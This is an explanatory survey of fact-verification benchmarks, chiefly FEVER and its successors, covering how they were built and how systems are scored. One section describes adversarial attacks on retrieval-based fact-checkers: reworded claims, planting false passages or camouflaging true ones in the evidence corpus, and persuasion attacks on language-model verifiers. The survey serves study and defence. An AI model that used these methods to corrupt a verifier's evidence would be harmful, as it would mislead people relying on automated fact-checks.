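# Robustness benchmarks for fact verification: FEVER, its successors and adversarial evidence

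## Fact verification and the ways it can be attacked

Fact verification is the task of checking a short factual statement, the claim, against a collection of texts, the evidence corpus. A system searches the corpus for relevant passages and then gives a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle the matter. Researchers in natural language processing took up the task because false statements spread online faster than human fact-checkers can examine them. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the field's most widely used test, a dataset of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. In a robustness benchmark, the tester deliberately alters the claims or the evidence and measures whether the verdicts remain reliable.

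### One claim through three steps

One claim in FEVER is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Supporting it requires combining a sentence from each of two Wikipedia pages. The page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots gives "Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County, and the page on Los Angeles County describes it as the most populous county in the country.

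A standard system reaches that verdict in three steps. Document retrieval searches the whole corpus for a handful of pages related to the claim. Sentence selection picks out the few sentences in those pages that bear most closely on the claim, often no more than five. Claim verification then produces the verdict from the claim and the selected sentences. The retriever handles the first two steps and the verifier handles the last. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) found that most FEVER systems follow this sequence, although some merge sentence selection and verification into one model.

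Errors at one stage affect the stages after it. The example claim names the riots but not the county, so a retriever that looks up the names in a claim will find the riots page and may well miss the county page. The verifier then receives only the fact that the riots happened in Los Angeles County, which is not enough to properly confirm anything about population. In Thorne and colleagues' baseline system, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that had any. After sentence selection, the figure was 44.22%. Retrievers have improved a great deal since 2018, but a verifier still cannot use evidence that the earlier stages miss.

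FEVER's three verdicts are Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo (NEI). Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one of the sources against which a claim might be checked. They told annotators to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. Under this guidance, a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is NEI. The dataset does not always follow this standard. Bekoulis and colleagues reproduce a FEVER item in which a sentence about the superhero Rogue appearing in American comic books refutes the claim that she appears in Canadian ones, which is doubtful by the same reasoning. Because the line between Refuted and NEI is not sharp, a system that confuses the two has made a less clear error than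 one that labels a refuted claim Supported.

For Supported and Refuted claims, the annotators also marked the sentences that justify the verdict, called the gold evidence. In the Rodney King example, the gold evidence is both sentences, so a system that returns only one has not returned a complete set. About one claim in six (16.82%) needs more than one sentence. NEI claims have no gold evidence.

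The last of the three steps closely resembles an older task, natural language inference, in which a system is given a passage and decides whether it entails or contradicts a statement. In fact verification the system also has to find the passage, and the claim may offer little help. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii. The search also lets an attacker interfere with the retriever or the corpus, neither of which exists in natural language inference. Some experiments remove the search by giving the verifier the gold evidence. In this gold-evidence setting the task is inference again, and the results don't measure the retriever's performance.

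Large language models have increasingly taken over the verifier's job since FEVER appeared (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*). The steps stay much the same, but such a verifier has a lot of parametric knowledge (facts stored during training), so it may already have an answer before it reads any evidence.

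### What a tester can alter

A tester can change the claim, the evidence, or both as a pair. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 attacks, of which 38 alter claims, 13 alter evidence, and two alter pairs. The term "attack" is loose here, because much of the work on altered claims served to expose weaknesses in models and datasets, with no hostile party in mind. In that work, the researchers assumed that the corpus was factual.

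Altering a claim can make either the retriever or the verifier fail. If the example is reworded to mention "a series of riots in 1992" without Rodney King's name, it is vaguer but still checkable in principle, and a retriever that depends on names no longer has his name to search for. The survey describes attacks of this kind, in which "Harvard University" becomes "university". A change of style alone can also impair retrieval. When one group rephrased FEVER claims in conversational English, the recall of a Wikipedia-based retriever (the share of relevant pages it found) fell from 90% to 72.2%. Other alterations, such as combining several facts in one claim, leave retrieval intact but cause the verifier to err. Liu and colleagues add that in any such test the altered claim must remain fluent and its label correct, since otherwise a wrong verdict may reflect only the system's sensitivity to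 noise.

An attack on the evidence changes the corpus but not the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, distinguish planting, which introduces false evidence to support a wrong claim, from camouflaging, which alters true evidence so that the system can't find or use it. If someone removed the population ranking from the Los Angeles County page, the retriever might miss the page, or the verifier might receive a sentence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. In both cases, the verdict is expected to change from Supported to NEI.

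Attacks that plant text are harder because they face what Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, call a dual constraint. The planted passage must rank high enough in the search to reach the verifier, and it must then push the verifier towards a particular wrong label. Success rates from attacks on retrieval alone therefore do not carry over to fact verification, because the verifier may disregard gibberish even when it ranks first.

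In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second pair that has the same relation but states a contrary fact. In one original pair, a sentence about Aristotle joining Plato's Academy supports the claim that he spent time in Athens. In the new pair, an invented sentence stating that he never visited the city supports the claim that he did not go there. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more pairs, both labelled Refuted. Each claim now occurs once with each label, so its wording gives no clue to the verdict. The verifier receives the pairs directly, without a retriever. The test can expose a verifier that has learned to judge claims by their wording.

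### Two demands that can conflict

Researchers use "robust" for two properties of a fact verification system. One is responsiveness, which means that the verdict should change when the evidence changes in substance. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title was correct until July 2019, when she won one. A system that reads her updated Wikipedia page should now reject the claim. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, argue that these systems should be judged by how well they adjust to new evidence.

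The other property is resistance, meaning that false evidence should not determine the verdict. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) observe that a working fact-checker will have to rely on sources that may contain the same misinformation as the claim. News about a recent event is the obvious example, but established reference works can have the same problem. Du and colleagues cite the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, which had a nationalist bias for at least ten years.

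It is hard to specify a verifier that is both responsive to evidence and resistant to false evidence. Schuster and colleagues (2021) use the claim "Tom Hanks was honored by a president". They require a model to call it true on the real evidence and to switch to false when given a contrasting passage, even though that passage is fictional. The switch shows that the model uses the evidence it is given, but it is also a failure of resistance, because an invented passage has overturned a correct verdict. A verifier that sees only one claim and one passage may be unable to distinguish a genuine correction from a competent forgery. It would need something else, such as other passages, information about the source, or its own parametric knowledge, but the Tom Hanks test is meant to discourage reliance on parametric knowledge.

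One possible solution is for the verifier to follow whatever evidence it receives while someone else keeps the corpus clean. Schuster and colleagues lean towards this approach when they note that Wikipedia's editors usually correct popular pages quickly. The Croatian case is one reason not to depend on it. Another is that systems judging claims about breaking news have no settled corpus to keep clean.

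A similar tension exists in image classification. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits that had been hardened against small changes to the image. Some small changes matter, though, since altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One hardened model had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under changes up to a fixed size, assuming that such changes never alter which digit the image shows. The researchers then altered images by hand within that limit so that people read a different digit, and the model agreed with the human readers only 12% of the time. Their argument concerns images and a numerical measure of distance between them, so it does not prove that fact verification must face the same trade-off. It does show that training a model to ignore small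 changes can make it miss changes that matter, a harm that the usual robustness score does not measure.

The issue has come up again with language models that answer from retrieved text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) argues that a method which simply discounts retrieved passages would improve factual accuracy when the text is misleading, but would hurt performance whenever the user wants the text followed. The paper proposes a method that uses the user's intent to decide between the two. That helps when users state what they want, but a person who asks whether a claim is true normally wants the system to follow good evidence and reject bad evidence, and cannot tell it in advance which is which.

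### What the attacker can see

How alarming a successful attack is depends partly on what the attacker had to know. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model, including its internal parameters, while one with black-box access can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that, in practice, the type of access often depends on whether a company releases its model or offers it only through a web interface.

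An attacker's access can also differ between the components. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested attackers with white-box and with black-box access to the retriever, but gave none of them white-box access to the verifier. Liu and colleagues found that most tests with altered claims assume black-box access and that white-box attacks on verifiers remain underexplored, a gap that matters more now that capable models are free to download. An attack that works without inside knowledge is a practical worry, but a system that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who knows more. Access to the corpus is separate from access to the model, since someone who knows nothing about the model may still be able to edit a web page that the system uses as evidence.

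### Why accuracy on untouched data is not enough

An ordinary benchmark pairs each claim with one fixed set of evidence, which is meant to be true. Verifiers that work in different ways can therefore earn similar scores. One might follow the passage, another might recall the fact from training, and a third might rely on phrasing that happens to correlate with a label. When all three methods lead to the same verdict, accuracy does not show which one a verifier used.

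In 2019, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, then a widely used language model, to label FEVER claims without showing it any evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, where always guessing one label would give 33.3%. The 2021 paper that contains the Tom Hanks example tested a FEVER-trained model on pairs of nearly identical passages with opposite implications for the claim, and the model changed its verdict in only 56% of cases. Both results describe older models, but they are still reasons to doubt that a model with high accuracy is responding to the evidence.

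A benchmark cannot measure resistance to false evidence if it contains none. Du and colleagues observed in 2022 that benchmarks at the time assumed a corpus of valid, factual information, and in 2026 Qazi and colleagues still described most fact-checking research as making that assumption.

Sun and colleagues measured both properties in seven language models, none newer than 2025. Their correction rate is the share of claims a model had wrong from memory and got right after reading accurate evidence. Their persistence rate is the share it had right from memory and kept right after reading misleading evidence. From memory alone, Qwen3-32B was correct on 87.72% of claims and Deepseek-v3 on 64.17%. After reading misleading evidence, Qwen was still correct on 44.70% of all claims and Deepseek on 45.06%, so Qwen's lead of more than 23 points disappeared. The gap of less than half a point is closer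 to a tie than to the reversal of the ranking that the researchers describe. The starting figures also come from a test without evidence, not from a benchmark such as FEVER.

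## Building FEVER and scoring systems on it

Before FEVER, researchers had little data for training fact verification systems. Thorne and colleagues describe one earlier dataset of 106 claims and another of about 12,800 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The PolitiFact claims came with written justifications, but not in a form that a program could use as evidence. Thorne and colleagues therefore had annotators write claims from Wikipedia in one stage and label them in another. All 50 annotators were native speakers of American English, and 25 of them only wrote claims.

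### Writing the claims

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, consisting of 5,000 of the most visited pages and the pages they linked to. Each annotator received a randomly chosen sentence and used it to write claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject.

Claims that only restated the sentence would have been too easy to check, while claims from an annotator's general knowledge might have had no evidence in Wikipedia. As a compromise, each sentence came with a "dictionary" of its linked terms, which gave the opening sentence of each term's page. For example, the page on India has a sentence naming the country's neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China calls it the world's most populous country. An annotator could combine these to write that India shares a land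 border with the world's most populous country. A system needs text from both pages to confirm that claim.

The annotators then altered the claims in six ways, which the dataset's creators call mutations. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Mutation | Example | If the original claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Also true |
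| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK | False |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | Could be either |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Could be either |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | Could be either |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | Also true |

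Three of the six mutation types do not determine whether the new claim is true. This is one reason the labels had to come from a fresh check against Wikipedia.

Annotators had the most trouble with negation. In trials, most struggled to do more than insert the word "not", so Thorne and colleagues supplied more examples and changed the interface to highlight any mutation containing the word. Some habits of phrasing remained, and they later allowed models to guess many labels from the claim alone. The finished claims are short, averaging 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

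### Labelling them and marking the evidence

In the labelling stage, annotators knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. Their screen showed the introduction of that page and of every page linked from it, and they could add any other Wikipedia page by its URL. The instructions advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Annotators who chose Supported or Refuted also marked the sentences that justified the choice, and grouped those that were sufficient only in combination.

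A claim can therefore have several sets of gold evidence, each sufficient on its own. Annotators marked more than one sentence for 31.75% of claims, but that figure includes alternatives. Only 16.82% of claims, the figure given earlier, require a combination of sentences. For 12.15% of all claims, the evidence came from more than one page. Most claims thus need only one well-chosen sentence, and FEVER mainly tests whether a system can find and read it.

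The 185,445 claims fall into three parts:

| Part | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |
| Blind test | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |

These are the parts used in the first FEVER competition, as described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). The original dataset paper had split the middle row into a development set and a test set of 9,999 claims each, and held back the last row for the competition. Two results "on the FEVER test set" may therefore refer to different claims. In both arrangements, all the claims written from one page stay in the same part, so a system can't learn facts from training claims and then be tested on claims from the same page.

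Supported claims make up 55% of the training data but a third of the test data, because the organisers randomly discarded claims from the larger classes until each label was equally common in the evaluation sets. A model that learns to favour Supported in training will therefore lose accuracy on the test set.

### How reliable the annotations are

The dataset excludes claims that annotators skipped during labelling (1.01% of the claims), found to contain typing errors (2.11%) or flagged as too vague (6.63%, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered.").

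To measure agreement on the labels, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and obtained a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If those claims had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, two annotators would agree about 38% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.6841 would mean they actually agreed roughly 80% of the time. Thorne and colleagues considered this kappa encouraging because a well-known natural language inference dataset had reached 0.7 on the simpler task of judging a passage already supplied.

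The second check concerned the evidence. Expert "super-annotators" took 1% of the data and, with no suggested time limit, searched the whole of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Of the evidence the ordinary annotators had marked, 95.42% matched the experts' selections (precision), but they had found only 72.36% of what the experts selected (recall). Some of the missed evidence was redundant. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a super-annotator added 34 sentences, most of them entries in a list of his films.

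The dataset's creators checked 227 items and judged 91.2% correct. Only four had the wrong label, and most of the other annotation errors involved a correct label with insufficient evidence. The labels therefore look more trustworthy than the evidence annotations, although the creators were judging how well others had followed guidelines they wrote themselves.

### Valid evidence that nobody marked

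Missing gold evidence matters because the scoring program can only compare a system's sentences with the marked ones. For example, a system might correctly label the Akshay Kumar claim Supported and return a sentence about a film he starred in. If the original annotator marked only the opening line of his page, the system gets no credit for its evidence.

Annotators missed evidence often enough to affect the results. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 predictions in which their first system had failed on the label or the evidence. In 21.85% of them, the system had retrieved new evidence that the annotators had not identified. In five cases the new evidence contradicted the gold evidence, either because the system had confused two subjects or because Wikipedia was inconsistent. For example, one page listed Pakistan's economy as the 41st largest in the world and another listed it as the 42nd.

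After the 2018 competition, volunteers from the teams and three organisers re-examined evidence that the entries had returned. They had covered 618 claims by the time Thorne and colleagues wrote up the competition. They found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled Supported or Refuted, and 280 of those sets were a single sentence. They also found 87 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo (NEI) that Wikipedia settled, 44 as Supported and 43 as Refuted.

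Those 87 errors are more serious than a missing alternative sentence, because a system that finds the decisive passage and gives the right verdict is marked wrong on its label as well as its evidence. They amount to 14% of the re-examined claims, but the share in the whole test set is probably lower, because the organisers favoured claims that many systems had got wrong. Such errors are unsurprising, because the guidelines reserve NEI for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. An annotator with a few pages and three minutes cannot establish that, so in practice NEI often means only that one person found no evidence.

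### Where Refuted ends and NEI begins

Even with all the evidence in view, annotators had to decide how much a sentence implied. To refute "Shakira is Canadian", Thorne and colleagues wanted something more explicit than a description of her as a Colombian singer, such as a sentence stating that Canada had denied her citizenship. Many readers would reject the claim from the description alone, because in conversation people usually take "Colombian" as a full description of someone's nationality.

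The annotators needed further rules for similar cases. A person has only one birthplace, so a sentence that names a different one refutes a claim about where someone was born. A page that introduces someone as an actor doesn't refute the claim that he was a lawyer, because a list of jobs may be incomplete. To refute the claim that someone appeared in a film, the evidence must show that the person was born after its release or first appeared on screen years later.

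The guidelines don't apply this caution consistently. They give "Water occurs artificially" as an example of a claim refuted by a sentence that says water also occurs in nature. Water can do both, just as a person can hold two citizenships, so by the reasoning of the Shakira case the label should be NEI.

Annotators can also use background knowledge without noticing. An annotator who sees the claim "David Beckham was with United" next to Beckham's page will accept a sentence about Manchester United as support. A system that receives only the claim lacks that context, and Wikipedia describes many things called United, including an airline. Thorne and colleagues include the page name in the dataset but say systems should use it only in training and development.

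### The FEVER score

Label accuracy is the share of claims that a system labels correctly. The FEVER score is also a share of claims, but it counts a Supported or Refuted claim only if the label is correct and the sentences the system returns include every sentence of at least one gold evidence set. An NEI claim has no gold evidence, so it needs only the correct label.

This definition, from the shared-task paper, does not limit how many sentences a system may return, but by default the scoring program reads only the first five for each claim. Without a cap, a system could collect the gold evidence by returning whole pages.

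A small invented batch shows how the two measures can differ. Lake Orrin, Norland and Tessa Vane are fictional, and "Orrin 1" means the first sentence on the page about the lake.

| Claim | Right label and gold evidence | System's answer | Label point | FEVER point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Orrin is in Norland. | Supported: Orrin 1 | Supported: Orrin 1, Orrin 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tessa Vane was born in the capital of Norland. | Supported: Vane 1 together with Norland 2 | Supported: Vane 1 | 1 | 0 |
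| Lake Orrin is a reservoir. | Refuted: either Orrin 2 or Norland 5 | Refuted: Norland 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tessa Vane never left Norland. | Refuted: Vane 4 | Refuted: Vane 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Tessa Vane owned a boat. | NEI | NEI | 1 | 1 |
| Lake Orrin froze over in 1911. | NEI | Supported: Orrin 5 | 0 | 0 |

The system labels five of the six claims correctly, so its label accuracy is 83.3%, but its FEVER score is 50%. It loses the point for the claim about Vane's birthplace because it returned only half of the evidence. Vane 1 gives the city where she was born, but not the country whose capital it is. The system may have guessed the missing fact or remembered it.

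For the claim that Vane never left Norland, suppose that Vane 6 mentions her years abroad but the annotator overlooked it. The system's label and evidence would both be correct, but it would earn no point because Vane 6 is not in the gold evidence. Adding Vane 6 to the gold evidence would raise the FEVER score to 66.7% with no change in the system.

Returning the irrelevant sentence Orrin 4 does not lower the score, because the evidence only has to include a complete set. Many systems therefore return extra sentences, within the cap, to improve their chances of including one. NEI claims require no evidence, so a system that answered NEI to every claim in a balanced test would score 33.3% on both measures.

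The FEVER score cannot exceed label accuracy, and the difference is the share of claims that a system labels correctly without returning a complete set of gold evidence. A large difference suggests weak retrieval, gaps in the gold evidence, or a verifier that bases its verdicts on something other than the evidence.

### The first systems, in 2018

Thorne and colleagues built the first system from existing parts. It ranked pages, and then sentences within them, by the words they shared with the claim, giving rarer words more weight. It then passed five sentences to a small neural network trained for natural language inference.

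The NEI claims had no gold evidence to train the network on, so Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes, a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia and a sentence from the page that the retriever ranked closest to the claim. When the network received the right evidence directly, training with random sentences gave higher accuracy (88.00% against 80.82%), but in the full system it gave a lower FEVER score (23.53% against 32.57%). The network trained on random sentences had learned to answer NEI when the text was plainly unrelated to the claim. A working retriever usually returns sentences on the right subject, and when these didn't settle the claim, the network classified them as support or refutation. Three-way results in the gold-evidence setting therefore depend heavily on what the tester supplies for the NEI claims.

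On the dataset paper's test set, the better version had a label accuracy of 50.91% and a FEVER score of 31.87%. Always answering NEI would have given a slightly higher FEVER score. In 58.27% of the failures that Thorne and colleagues examined by hand, the system had retrieved no correct evidence.

The 2018 competition attracted 23 teams, and 19 of them beat this baseline, which scored 27.45% on the blind test set. Eight teams scored below the 33.3% that a system would get by answering NEI every time. The winner, a team from the University of North Carolina, reached a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%. Its retriever matched words in the claim to page titles and also used page-visit counts. On that test set, label accuracy exceeded the FEVER score by 21 points for the baseline and only four for the winner, so most of the winner's correct labels came with complete evidence.

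The results also show that the score gives little weight to the precision of the evidence. The second-placed team, from University College London, scored 62.52% although only 22.16% of the sentences it returned were gold evidence. Another team, Papelo, had a precision of 92.18% but found complete evidence for only about half of the claims that needed it, and came fourth with 57.36%. Papelo's short lists might well have been more useful to a person checking the output.

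These systems all predate today's language models, and their scores are now of historical interest. But the competition established the FEVER score as the usual way to rank systems.

### Full-pipeline results in 2025 and 2026

The competition series has since moved to other data. Its 2025 edition, FEVER 8, used AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The winning score of 0.33 reported in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) is therefore a score on AVeriTeC, not on the FEVER dataset.

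Recent papers that return to the original claims often change the task. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 95.2% accuracy on FEVER for a verifier that has to find its evidence in the whole of Wikipedia. The paper merges Refuted and NEI into a single "Unsupported" label because it considers the distinction highly subjective. That is reasonable given cases like Shakira's, but it removes the hardest boundary in the dataset. It also makes guessing more effective, since a system that always answered Unsupported would be right on two-thirds of a test balanced across the three original labels. The 95.2% is good evidence that the system can recognise support when it finds it, but it can't be compared with the 64.21% of 2018, which required a three-way verdict and complete evidence.

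Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, kept all three labels. They tested the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an openly available language model, on 100 FEVER claims. In one condition, the evidence corpus held only 46 passages, chosen from the gold evidence for those claims, so almost any search would succeed. Label accuracy was 81.0% with their standard retriever. With only 100 claims, many of them variants of one another, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower.

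Some of the errors occurred even though the model had the evidence it needed. One claim stated that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. It concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no passage backing this verdict and replaced it with NEI. Across the study's three datasets, which also included FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, the system answered NEI to 34 claims that had a definite label. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

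Pavlíček and colleagues report that accuracy on the same claims fell by 17 to 29 points across the three datasets when the standard retriever searched the full Wikipedia copy of 5.4 million pages. For FEVER, that would mean an accuracy between 52% and 64%. On the Wikipedia datasets, the drop came from claims whose correct label was NEI. This is probably because the small corpus often contained nothing about the subject of an NEI claim, which made the label easy to predict, whereas the full copy nearly always contains something related. The 2018 network trained on random sentences had the same weakness.

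This model is small and was run in compressed form, and the much larger systems of 2026 may do considerably better. The claims also came from FEVER's training data, and the researchers had used them while developing their system. The experiment does show that a modern language model can still do poorly on the original three-way task when it has to search the whole corpus. None of these results is a 2025 or 2026 equivalent of the 2018 FEVER scores, because none combines three labels, a search of all of Wikipedia and a requirement for complete evidence.

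### Gold evidence, and answers from memory

Accuracy is higher when the verifier receives the gold evidence and the NEI claims are left out. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested several models this way before attacking them, and also tested each model on the claim alone. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, but with summaries of retrieved Wikipedia text instead of gold evidence. Both studies used 6,666 claims, half Supported and half Refuted, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

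| Model | Claim alone | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, trained on FEVER | 81.4% | 94.3% (gold) |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on FEVER | 82.8% | 90.3% (gold) |
| Mistral-7B, trained on FEVER | 84.4% | 91.4% (gold) |
| Llama-3-8B, not trained on FEVER | 75.3% | 89.3% (gold) |
| GPT-4o | 88.70% | 89.34% (retrieved summaries) |

Both papers appeared in 2026, but every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, scores best with gold evidence. When a model is given the right sentences and only two possible labels, FEVER has been close to solved for some time, so a better model has little room to score higher.

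The results without evidence are more troubling for using FEVER to test whether systems read. The models trained on FEVER may owe part of their accuracy to patterns of phrasing learned in training. That explanation is weaker for the Llama model, which was not trained on FEVER and still got three-quarters of the claims right. If it answered correctly whenever it had learned the fact, and otherwise guessed with a 50% chance of being right, its accuracy of 75.3% would mean that it had learned about half of the facts. The same calculation gives about 77% for GPT-4o. These are only rough estimates, because real models don't guess at random and may label an odd-sounding claim as false without having learned anything about its subject. But they are plausible for claims about popular Wikipedia pages, which language models are trained on. Some models may even have been trained on the benchmark's own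 claims and labels, a risk that Leite and colleagues acknowledge.

Evidence still cut the untrained Llama model's error rate from 24.7% to 10.7%. GPT-4o improved by less than a percentage point. It may not have used the evidence, or the summaries in Li and colleagues' test may not have contained the facts it lacked.

The FEVER score offers some protection here, because a model that can answer from memory must still produce the evidence sentences. But the score doesn't show that the model used them, since a model can retrieve complete evidence and still answer from memory. NEI claims also offer protection, because Supported is the wrong answer for a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Parametric knowledge can therefore lead to errors on NEI claims, which these tests leave out.

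A model's memory can also be more up to date than the evidence corpus. The guidelines use an example claim that India borders the world's most populous country, which was correct according to Wikipedia in June 2017. India's population has since overtaken China's, so a model that relied on current knowledge might reject the claim. FEVER would count that as an error because its labels are based on the 2017 text.

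## Choosing among FEVER's successors

FEVER's annotators wrote short claims for the dataset, and a single sentence from the introduction of a Wikipedia page settles most of them. Later datasets change one or more of these conditions. They also tend to change the possible verdicts or the scoring rule, so their scores aren't comparable with FEVER scores. VitaminC mainly tests whether a system's verdict changes when the evidence does, while the datasets below change what a system has to find and read.

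### Claims that need several pages

In FEVER, the words of a claim are often enough to find the right Wikipedia page. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduced 26,171 claims that are much harder to look up. Annotators wrote them from the questions and answers in HotpotQA, where each question requires two Wikipedia pages. In some claims, they then replaced a name with a description from a third page, and sometimes another name with a description from a fourth.

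The first version of one claim stated that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in a NASCAR racing series. The three-page version replaced Carpentier's name with a description of him as Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. A four-page version described the car as the model that Trevor Bayne drives. A system has to work out who and what the claim is about before it can look up the facts. When Jiang and colleagues searched by matching words, the top 100 pages included all the necessary ones for 80% of two-page claims, 39% of three-page claims and 16% of four-page claims.

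HoVer has only two verdicts, Supported and Not-Supported. Its annotators originally used FEVER's three, but when another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched. Merging Refuted and NEI raised agreement to 90%. The difficulty is the same as in the Shakira example, since the fact that Christian Bale made a 2010 film with an English director doesn't rule out his making another that year with an American director.

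The HoVer score counts a claim if the system predicts the correct label and returns at least one gold sentence from every page in the gold evidence. This is looser than FEVER's requirement of a complete evidence set, but it also applies to Not-Supported claims, so a system can't earn points from labels alone, as it can on FEVER's NEI claims.

The best system in the original HoVer paper, which used BERT, scored 15.32% on the test set, while people scored 81% on a sample of 100 claims. Label accuracy on HoVer is a poor guide to whether a system found the required evidence. Another version of the system labelled 73.7% of the development claims correctly but had a HoVer score of only 14.5%, so about four in five of its correct labels came without that evidence. Many of those labels may have been guesses, since a model given only the claims labelled 63.7% of them correctly.

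HoVer remains in use, for example in *ClaimPKG* (2025), but later results often don't measure the same thing as the original ones. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024) gives the verifier the gold evidence and reports macro-F1, which weights each label equally. Supplying the evidence removes the search that made HoVer difficult, so such results can't show how far systems have improved on the original 15.32%.

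### Tables as well as sentences

FEVER leaves out tables, although Wikipedia keeps many of its election results, sports records and film credits in them. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has 87,026 claims to check against text and tables. Each annotator received either four consecutive sentences or a table from anywhere in a Wikipedia page, and wrote three claims. The first used only that material, the second had to go beyond it, and the third altered one of the first two in much the same ways as FEVER's mutations. The claims average 25.3 tokens, well over twice the length of FEVER's.

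The evidence corpus consists of whole Wikipedia pages, with 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables. About 40% of the gold evidence sets contain only sentences and a third contain only table cells. The rest combine the two.

FEVEROUS uses FEVER's three verdicts but labels as Refuted some claims that FEVER would label NEI. Aly and colleagues considered NEI an unnatural label for "Shakira is Canadian", so they told annotators to choose Refuted if the claim would have misled them, given the evidence they had found. A verifier that has learned FEVER's stricter rule may therefore lose points on FEVEROUS even when it applies that rule correctly.

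The scoring rule resembles FEVER's and limits evidence to five sentences and 25 table cells. However, annotators also marked the most relevant evidence for NEI claims, and a system must return it to earn the point, so answering NEI every time without evidence earns nothing.

The FEVEROUS baseline scored 0.18 on the test set and found complete evidence for 29% of the claims. A version that used only sentences scored 0.12, and one that used only tables scored 0.05. The 2021 FEVER competition used the same data and scoring. As with HoVer, some later work has made the task easier. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* uses only the FEVEROUS claims that depend on text and supplies the gold evidence, which removes the tables and the search.

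FEVEROUS has an advantage for anyone worried that models can guess verdicts without using the evidence. A model that saw only the claims reached an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for always choosing the most common label, a much smaller margin than on FEVER. Aly and colleagues checked throughout the annotation for words strongly associated with a verdict.

Its main drawback is the shortage of NEI claims, which make up only 5% of the dataset and 3% of the training data. Even with gold evidence and extra artificial NEI examples in training, the baseline's F1 score was 0.34 on NEI claims, compared with 0.89 on Supported ones. Camouflaging attacks are meant to turn a Supported verdict into NEI, so their results are hard to interpret if the verifier rarely recognises missing evidence.

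### Scientific claims and Chinese Wikipedia

SciFact covers more specialised subjects than FEVER, which uses popular Wikipedia topics. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) describes it as pairing expert-written claims with curated scientific abstracts and rationales, the passages that justify a verdict. A model is less likely to have learned the verdict on a specialised claim in advance, though its training data may well include the relevant papers. Researchers have also run evidence attacks on SciFact, so it can be used to test whether an attack that works on encyclopedia text also works on scientific writing.

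*CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeats FEVER's procedure in Chinese. Its 30,012 claims have the same three verdicts, and its evidence corpus contains the introductions of 1,187,751 Chinese Wikipedia pages. The writers altered claims in the same six ways, but had to negate them without simple negation words such as "not". About 88% of the claims with evidence need only one page, so CFEVER tests systems in another language but requires them to combine about as much evidence as FEVER does.

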